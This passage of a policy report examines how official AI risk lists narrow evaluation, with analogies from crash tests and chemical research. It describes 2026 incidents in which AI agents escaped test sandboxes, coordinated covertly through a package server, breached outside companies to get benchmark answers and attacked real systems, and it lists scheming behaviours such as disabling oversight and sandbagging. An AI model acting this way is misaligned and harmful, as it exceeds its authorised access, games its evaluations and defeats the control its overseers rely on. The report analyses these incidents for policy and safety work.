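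The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, too many for people to classify by hand, so experts labelled a sample of 597 and the researchers checked three language models against those labels. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed well with the experts, and the researchers used it to classify the rest. It could assign each question to more than one of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, one fewer of each than in the final Code.

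| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 |
| CBRN capability | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

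Discrimination has more than 3,000 times as many questions as CBRN weapons, even though the EU had dropped discrimination from its compulsory list and every signatory must assess CBRN weapons. Official guidance can't explain this pattern, because about 89% of the questions come from two benchmarks, MMLU and BBQ, that researchers had published by 2022, before governments began naming targets.

Question counts are also a poor measure of effort. An uplift study with a few dozen participants might cost more than thousands of multiple-choice questions. Nearly all the discrimination questions (96.4%) come from BBQ, which is one team's work. Many of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions that the classifier counted because a wrong answer could be made up. Prandi and colleagues also left out the confidential tests that groups such as METR and Apollo Research run for developers, and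 those are where one would expect to find work on loss of control.

They calculated that 88.2% of the questions bear on the Code's category of harmful manipulation. That figure needs particular care because it includes questions about hallucination and bias, which needn't involve any strategic distortion. Only the 642 questions about manipulating, persuading or deceiving test harmful manipulation directly.

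More recent work has started to follow the official list. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted them under the Code's four compulsory risks, and tested 18 models. They reworded the items and placed them in simulated workplaces so that models couldn't do well just by remembering published questions. A public website grades each company on each of the four risks and overall, but gives no separate grade for discrimination or privacy.

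This is probably the clearest example so far of an official list determining what the public sees. It could also strengthen the attention channel, because a reader could easily take a company's B+ as a grade for safety in general. When 21 volunteers tried the website, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that some harms may be missing and have published their code so that others can add benchmarks. They mostly reused existing tests, so the project doesn't show that anyone gave up work on other risks.

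### What developers and outsiders report

Reuel and colleagues looked at the subjects that short lists leave out. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, most of them by outside researchers. They scored each one on seven subjects, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result properly). The subjects were bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

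Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside evaluations of each subject, so a paper on bias was likely to describe its bias test in detail, while a developer's report was included even if it didn't mention bias. The scores also measure how much a source discloses, not how good its tests are. Still, outside researchers were doing a good deal of work on subjects that the American and British security lists omit.

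Developers' own reporting has declined for some subjects. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The score for bias fell from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, before recovering to 1.09 the next quarter. Some of these averages cover only four models, so those for single quarters are unreliable, but Reuel and colleagues found similar declines across successive models from the same company. Meta, for example, described its bias tests well for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release.

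Governments turned towards security risks in the same period, which fits the idea that official lists crowded out other subjects. But the ten people the researchers interviewed in September 2025 gave other explanations. One said that companies play down bias because of the political climate, and another that the environment had become a "touchy subject". Others mentioned a lack of staff or said that good tests didn't exist. A political climate is a form of government influence, but a different one from naming cyberattack as a target. In the same climate, developers might have reported just as little about bias even if officials had published a longer list.

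Sensitive content, such as hate speech, isn't on the American security lists either, yet developers and outsiders reported on it more consistently than on any other subject. The interviewees thought this was because offensive output damages a company's reputation and is easier to measure. Commercial demand can evidently sustain reporting on a subject without official support.

Company safety policies resemble the official lists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most focus on CBRN threats, advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, and only a minority cover harms such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation. Governments may have influenced the companies, but the companies may also have influenced governments, as Hugging Face suspected they did when the EU chose its compulsory risks. Both may also have listened to the same experts.

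None of these studies could show that guidance caused a gap, because none tracked listed and unlisted risks over the same period. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, which mostly concerned subjects such as biosecurity, and Prandi and colleagues looked at only one point in time. A better study would count outside tests of discrimination for several years before and after March 2025, when the EU stopped making that subject compulsory, and compare them with tests of a subject whose status didn't change. The searches for the social impacts study ended in October 2025, too soon after that change to detect much. It would also help to ask evaluators which projects they had dropped and why, since all ten interviews were with developers.

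### Crash tests on one side of the car

American crash tests provide better evidence of what happens to a danger just outside an official test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that car insurers fund, began driving cars into a barrier at 40 miles per hour so that only a quarter of the car's width hit it. The barrier was always on the driver's side, because many cars carry no front passenger.

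Manufacturers responded quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 of them changed the structure of 97 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of which then earned a good rating. To find out whether passengers had benefited too, the institute's engineers took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crash-tested them on the passenger side.

Only one of the seven vehicles, the Hyundai Tucson, performed well enough for a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The worst was the Toyota RAV4, whose structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the car than on the driver's side. The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visibly different structures on their two sides. Others looked the same on both sides, but some of those still protected the passenger less well than the driver.

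An older IIHS test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, also uses only the driver's side. When engineers repeated it on the passenger's side with the RAV4 and a Honda CR-V, both did about as well as on the driver's side. IIHS explained that many models are sold worldwide, and that countries where people drive on the left run the older test on the opposite side. Nobody else ran the newer test, so manufacturers had no similar reason to strengthen both sides. Two cars are a small sample, but generally careless engineering doesn't easily explain why the RAV4's passenger side did better in the older test than in the newer one.

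The narrow test may have been reasonable. According to *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers*, Toyota said it had made improvements after 2012 rather than wait until it could redesign both sides. The institute had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles sooner. *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (IIHS, 2023) later found that drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor.

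The gap also closed after the institute widened its test. It began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating (IIHS, *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings*, 2017). These were different kinds of vehicle from the seven in the earlier research, so the improvement is hard to measure exactly. But the institute had said in 2016 that it might add the test, and its engineers thought some manufacturers had taken note. By 2023, nearly every vehicle it tested was rated good on both sides.

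The crash tests show how manufacturers respond to a narrow test, which is a slightly different question from how independent testers respond. The closest parallel in AI is a developer that trains its model to refuse questions about weapons and does less about other harms. The results show that many passengers missed an improvement, but not that passengers became less safe than before 2012. In the effort model, this pattern looks more like unrelated work than competing work.

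The car crash-testing case is fairly encouraging about independent testing. A private tester found the gap in its own test and corrected it. Its insurers had a financial reason to care about passengers, and anyone with enough money can buy a car and crash it, but an AI evaluator can't buy a model that a company hasn't released.

### Chemicals that everyone already studies

Researchers can also concentrate on a few subjects without official encouragement. *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication* (Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues, 2011) counted the chemicals that appeared in 119,636 articles in 78 environmental journals between 2000 and 2009. Most articles mentioned several chemicals, so the count produced 760,056 links between articles and substances. Twenty environmental chemicals accounted for 12% of these links, although the database included several thousand substances.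 Copper had the most links (9,573), followed by lead (8,926).

About half of the articles with these 20 chemicals in their titles had appeared before 2000, so the field already knew a lot about them. Their ranking hardly changed during the decade. Grandjean and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have plenty. They suggest that researchers prefer metals partly because a common, inexpensive instrument can measure them. Supervisors pass on the methods they know, and funders find it easier to judge a proposal on a familiar substance.

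An official list did little to change this. In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency identified 13 widely produced chemicals as high priorities because too little was known about them. Together they had only 352 links to articles in the decade, and at least four had none. About 36 linked articles appeared a year before the agency published its list, 39 a year in the three years afterwards, and 34 in 2010.

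One chemical on the list, triclocarban, did attract more interest, with eight links between 2000 and 2006 and 35 between 2007 and 2010. Grandjean and colleagues don't establish whether the list was the reason. Three or four years is a short time for scientists to win a grant, do the research and publish it, so some of the list's effect may have come later.

This case weakens the argument that official lists cause narrow AI testing, because evaluators might have crowded into a few subjects anyway. Automatically scored cyber tasks are attractive in the same way as metals, because a team can produce a new result quickly with a method that reviewers understand. The case also gives less reason to expect that naming a neglected risk will bring it more research, since most scientists continued to study copper and lead after the American agency named the chemicals it wanted them to study.

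### Findings from outside the official lists

Important findings about unlisted risks had not become rare by 2025 and 2026, which suggests that narrow lists did not have a strong effect. Princeton University's study of reliability, the National Fair Housing Alliance's housing test, and Reuel and colleagues' work on social impacts all dealt with subjects outside the short security lists.

Some evaluators have also continued to build very broad tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) covers 94 kinds of risk, including social and environmental risks as well as catastrophic ones, and reports widespread weaknesses in leading models. This is evidence against the strong claim that official lists prevent people from building broad tests.

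It is less clear who paid for this work. The social impacts study came from a coalition whose members work at universities, nonprofit groups such as EleutherAI and companies such as Hugging Face, so their employers probably covered much of the cost. The housing test came from a civil rights organisation and the reliability study from a university. These organisations had their own reasons for choosing their subjects. A small evaluation firm that depends on contracts has less freedom to choose what it tests, so an official list would probably affect it sooner.

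Researchers could also do most of the work in these examples with models that were already available or documents that developers had published. Adan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Africa. African researchers had full control over the evaluation framework in only a few of the 12 projects, including a critique of a medical benchmark and a review of AI in higher education. These two projects didn't require running a model, so nobody could stop them by withdrawing computing or access.

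These successes are weak evidence about tests that were never run. When a researcher couldn't get access to a model, or a donor chose a cyber project instead, there is usually no publication to show it. Counting published work will therefore understate any narrowing.

A narrow list probably does little to stop people from testing released models for unlisted harms, at least when they have their own funding. It is more likely to matter where evaluators need a developer's help, because a developer that has already covered the listed risks can more easily refuse. Outsiders can do little without that help. For example, only about 8% of developers' release reports mentioned the treatment of data workers and content moderators, and outside researchers, who had few other sources of information, published almost nothing about it.

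## Can guidance steer testing without narrowing it?

A government that wants its list to attract investment without narrowing testing must consider how it writes and revises it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' systems in ways their developers had not predicted, which was a hard test for existing lists.

### The breaches of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks, with the models' usual refusals reduced. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they exploited unknown flaws in that server to reach the internet. Agents working on separate tasks also used the server as a message board to share discoveries.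 OpenAI (2026) had said in its first statement, on 21 July, that the models broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get ExploitGym's solutions, which they guessed might be stored there.

Anthropic then searched its own hacking tests and reported three incidents among 141,006 runs in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. Each time, according to the prompt, Anthropic's model Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in a contractor's test environment had left the connection open. Claude attacked real organisations while looking for a hidden flag. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

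In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. Anthropic revised that view in September, after its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and varied the evidence that the targets were real. Stronger evidence did not meaningfully change the model's actions until it was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. A regulator who relied on the July account might have asked only for better network settings.

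### What a hacking benchmark would have missed

Both companies were testing hacking capability when the breaches happened, so a lack of capability tests can't explain them. OpenAI might have learned from a high score that its sandbox wouldn't hold, since the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. A score would have helped Anthropic less, because Claude exploited weak passwords and used other basic techniques. A model well below a threshold for advanced hacking might have done similar damage. Capability scores also don't show whether a model will attack other people's computers without permission.

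Anthropic later tested whether models were willing to carry out a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. Researchers made the exploits deliberately easy so that skill would matter little. None of eight production models carried out the attack. Anthropic had trained a variant of one of them, Opus 4.8, to be more willing to cheat at its tasks, and that variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

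In another simulation, the only way to find the flag was to go beyond the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable of the models it compared, so ranking them by capability would not have identified the one that most often took severely harmful actions. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the software running the simulation tries to provoke bad behaviour. The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, also did harm only after correctly concluding that the setting was fake.

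The gap was therefore mostly in testing propensity, but an instruction to "test propensities" wouldn't have closed it. Anthropic already audited its models for misbehaviour before release and had reported milder forms of the same recklessness. But it had never given a model a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and with mixed signals about whether the setting was real. OpenAI didn't build a test of how readily models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym until after the incident. In that test, the rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, so a propensity result means little without a description of the setting.

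Monitoring would have helped regardless of what the tests covered. OpenAI was not running its monitors on these evaluations, and the company thinks its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The European list described the problem better than the American one. CAISI's remit leaves out loss of control, and Rozen reported that the new federal tests measure hacking capability. The EU's Code requires providers to assess the risk of loss of control, and Samwald and colleagues included "lawlessness" and "colluding" with other AI models among the propensities that providers should consider. But the Code requires a full assessment mainly before a model goes on the market, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. For models in development, providers must run lighter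 tests at points they choose themselves.

### How each list can change

Officials who want to add a risk after an incident face very different procedures:

| List | Who can propose a new risk | How long a change takes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, by changing the text | The AI Office leads; the Code's chairs wanted outside experts involved | A review at least every two years; the original took nine months to draft | New technology, changed risks or experience with the AI Act |
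| EU Code, through the open search | The AI Office, its scientific panel, or initiatives the Office endorses | No fixed wait | Information relevant to the model's risks |
| CAISI remit | The commerce secretary or the White House | As little as a day | No set standard |
| UK AISI research agenda | The institute and ministers | Less than a year for criminal misuse | The institute's own criteria, such as severity and government expertise |

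The European Commission has committed the AI Office to regular reviews of the Code, so the first should come by July 2027. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories will receive any new text and an invitation to sign it. They can withdraw at any time, so a demanding addition could lead some to leave. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs asked for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. It is hard to see how immediate updates would work if each company can decide whether to sign.

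Providers can also be slow to act on the open search, but the Code gives them some deadlines. They must reassess their safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks are inadequate. Serious incidents and near misses count as such reasons, even when they involve another company's similar model. OpenAI's breach could therefore require a competitor to reconsider its own tests.

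The American procedure is the fastest. Lutnick changed CAISI's remit with a statement, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the testing framework under Executive Order 14409 within its two-month deadline. But a fast procedure helps only if someone with authority wants to use it, and CAISI's page still gives the same three examples of risks as it did before the breaches. The EU's slower process had already required evaluations to cover loss of control before the breaches happened.

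### A required core with a duty to search

Of the five designs here, only the EU's combination of four compulsory risks and an open search is already in use on a large scale. Providers supply the resources it requires, mostly staff time.

The breaches revealed a weakness in this design. A provider could list "loss of control" in its assessment and still not anticipate agents leaving notes for one another in a package server. The Code's requirement for open-ended testing partly addresses this. The AI Office could also ask providers to explain briefly why they rejected each risk, which would add a few pages to each report and make a careless search easier to spot. But even a careful search does little for independent testing, because the developer still controls it.

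### Money and access for unlisted work

A government could reserve part of its evaluation budget, perhaps a fifth, for subjects outside its list. The simplified Holmstrom and Milgrom model suggests how much extra reward unlisted work would need. In the case where the two kinds of work compete (k = 0.5), the list cut unlisted effort from 0.67 to 0.27. Raising the reward for unlisted work from 1 to 1.3 brings that effort back to 0.67, while listed effort still rises from 0.67 to 1.27. In general, unlisted effort stays the same if:

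increase in w2 = k × increase in w1

The more the two kinds of work compete, the larger the reserve has to be. If they share tools and skills, so that k is negative, the evaluator needs no extra reward as long as donors don't move their money to listed subjects.

In the closest existing proposal, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that AI companies could dedicate part of their budget or computing to the science of evaluations, either voluntarily or under a mandate. This would support better methods but not necessarily tests of neglected risks.

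Money alone wouldn't get an evaluator access to an unreleased model. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the breach, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The agents had left their first message on 12 May. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Anthropic agreed to give METR at least eight weeks and transcripts from outside the period of its incidents. Evaluations that look beyond the government's list need terms like Anthropic's, because an evaluator looking for an unknown problem can't know in advance when it began. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could negotiate access for evaluators,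 which would also let officials see whether the contracts covered the right risks.

### Expiry dates and stated confidence

The Oxford memo warns about overconfident guidance, so officials could say how confident they are. For example, they might be very confident that cyberattack belongs on the list but have little confidence that current tests measure it well. Under the Code, companies must similarly state their assumptions and uncertainties when they estimate how soon a model will reach a new level of risk, and they may give a range of dates or a probability distribution.

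Funders may ignore such caveats. An expiry date is harder to ignore because an entry lapses unless officials renew it. An expiry date also goes further than the Code's regular review, after which the old list can continue unchanged.

Expiry dates give investors less certainty. If an entry lasts two years and a firm needs one year to build a test, the firm has only one year of assured sales. Officials could reduce this problem by letting the details expire before the subject does. For example, they might list cyberattack for five years but replace the tasks and threshold every year. A firm could then hire security experts with some confidence, and nobody would treat this year's tasks as a permanent definition of the risk.

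### Public risks with private test items

Executive Order 14409 comes close to this design, but it keeps the threshold secret as well as the tasks. A fuller version would describe the threshold in words.

The ExploitGym incident shows that evaluators must protect their tasks from the model being tested as well as from people. Once online, some agents read the benchmark's published paper and code, which made the correct flags easy to work out. Others tried to get private solutions from Hugging Face, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. A government would have to keep its answers on systems that the model can't reach and replace any tasks that leak.

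Private test items make results more trustworthy but do little to widen testing, because evaluators still see the same official subjects and have the same reasons to choose them.

### Rewards for finding a new risk

Software companies pay "bug bounties" to people who report security flaws. A government could similarly pay the first evaluator who demonstrates a serious AI risk that its guidance doesn't list, and promise to consider adding the risk. No government seems to offer such a reward.

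A prize pays only after success, which limits who can compete for it. If a study costs $200,000 and has a 5% chance of finding a serious new risk, the prize would have to be $4 million for the study to break even on average. Smaller prizes would mostly attract people who already had a salary or a grant.

Judges would also have to decide what counts as new. Anthropic regards the summer's failures as more severe versions of behaviour it had already reported. An evaluator who had shown in June how far that behaviour could go might have won nothing, although the warning would have been very useful. It would make sense to reward people who show that a known problem is much worse than previously thought, as well as people who find a new one.

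### Who should build which test

Even a well-designed list doesn't settle who should build the tests. Thurnherr and colleagues give eight criteria for deciding this, though they put the number at nine in their summary. Four concern the risk: the expertise it demands, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency of the test, and whether the builder has good reasons to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: the model access and technical skill it requires, its cost, and how easily a public body could check that the test works.

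Officials use these criteria to find out who could build a test. They then choose among the capable candidates by asking who would be fastest, who is independent enough, and whether anyone would notice a faulty test. Thurnherr and colleagues apply this to three examples:

| Test | Main considerations | Who should build it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons | Classified information, extensive access to the model | Government institutes |
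| Whether a model helps people make bioweapons using unclassified information, measured by uplift studies | Scarce biological expertise, little secret information, many uncertain routes to harm | Several outside groups with public funding, and possibly AI companies |
| Whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks, tested without access to its inner workings | Expertise inside and outside government, mostly unclassified information, uncertain threat models | Several outside groups with public funding, and possibly AI companies |

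The last two answers help prevent narrowing. If nobody knows which route to harm is most likely, several groups may test different routes, even though the government has named a single risk.

The criteria don't cover whether the organisation that builds a test can run it safely. OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's own sandbox, and Anthropic's incidents happened in a private contractor's environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access. No type of organisation is clearly the safe choice, so a government would have to check each organisation's precautions.

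Evaluators may also need more access than the cyber example suggests. Limited access may be enough to test whether a person can misuse a model, but testing whether the model will attack without being asked requires more. Investigators at both companies relied heavily on models' written reasoning, and two of the models involved were internal prototypes. By the memo's own criteria, developers would probably have to help build such a test. Outside evaluators would then need to verify it, because developers benefit from a reassuring result.

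### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Nine months before the breaches, Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) urged American defence, intelligence and standards agencies to test for scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend while hiding its abilities or aims. It proposed at least eight behaviours to look for:

- disabling oversight;
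- copying out its own weights;
- deliberately underperforming;
- sabotaging a task or system;
- secretly reporting information to others;
- gaming a reward;
- secretly gaining access to restricted tools;
- lying.

Apollo also wanted "control evaluations", which check whether safeguards would contain a model if its scheming went unnoticed. Agencies would decide beforehand what results they expected and write acceptable failure rates into contracts. They would then repeat the tests in realistic settings, starting with low-stakes ones, and send any worrying behaviour back to the laboratory for closer study.

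Apollo's proposal would have directed attention to several of the right problems. OpenAI's agents gamed a reward and gained access they weren't supposed to have, and control evaluations might have exposed the weak sandbox. But none of the eight behaviours covers agents on separate tasks joining forces, or a model harming strangers after persuading itself that they aren't real. Even specialists with a specific, well-chosen list missed part of what happened, which is a good reason to keep some testing open. Apollo was also asking the government to name Apollo's own speciality as a target. Its idea of sending surprising findings back for further tests is useful whatever the subject, because it gives officials a regular way to turn new evidence into new targets.

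*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI website that gives its authors' own views, focuses more on who helps choose the targets. It recommends input from industry, government, academia and civil society around the world, and a balance between standard tests and tests adapted to local languages, cultures and uses. It also suggests that what a company tests should depend on its place in the supply chain, so a model's developer and a firm that uses the model might have different targets. Broader consultation could bring neglected harms to officials' attention, but the roadmap doesn't explain how to choose when participants disagree. *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, connects the limits of today's tests to the way the United States governs emerging risks.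 CAISI's unchanged remit is a reasonable example.

### What each side could accept

Supporters of a short list could accept a required core if it stayed small, and would welcome private test items. They would probably resist the reserve, because CAISI couldn't spend that $2 million, a fifth of its annual budget, on testing for weapons or cyberattack risks. But the breaches give them a strong reason to add loss of control to their list. Agents have now escaped their developer's controls and compromised another company, so the risk is "demonstrable" even if the word means that harm has already happened.

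People who want a wide list would favour the duty to search, especially if providers had to explain why they rejected a risk. They would also support reserved funding for work on discrimination and privacy. Expiry dates would worry them, since a hostile government could remove a subject by not renewing it. They would still object to any core that left out discrimination.

People who want classified tests would get most of what they need if test items were kept private, and they could accept expiry dates for the tasks. They might also accept rewards, if finders reported dangerous discoveries confidentially. They would find it harder to accept a threshold described in words, because developers and foreign governments could learn from it something about what American agencies consider dangerous.

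Supporters of free choice would find the reserve and the rewards the most attractive designs. They would care more about access than the money, and would want evaluators rather than developers to set the scope. They could accept a required core as long as it didn't use up the time developers set aside for outsiders.

The size of the reserve may be the easiest point to negotiate, because someone who wants 10% and someone who wants 30% can agree on a figure in between. Whether discrimination belongs in the core is closer to a yes-or-no question. People's answers depend on which harms they consider worst, and none of the five designs resolves that disagreement.
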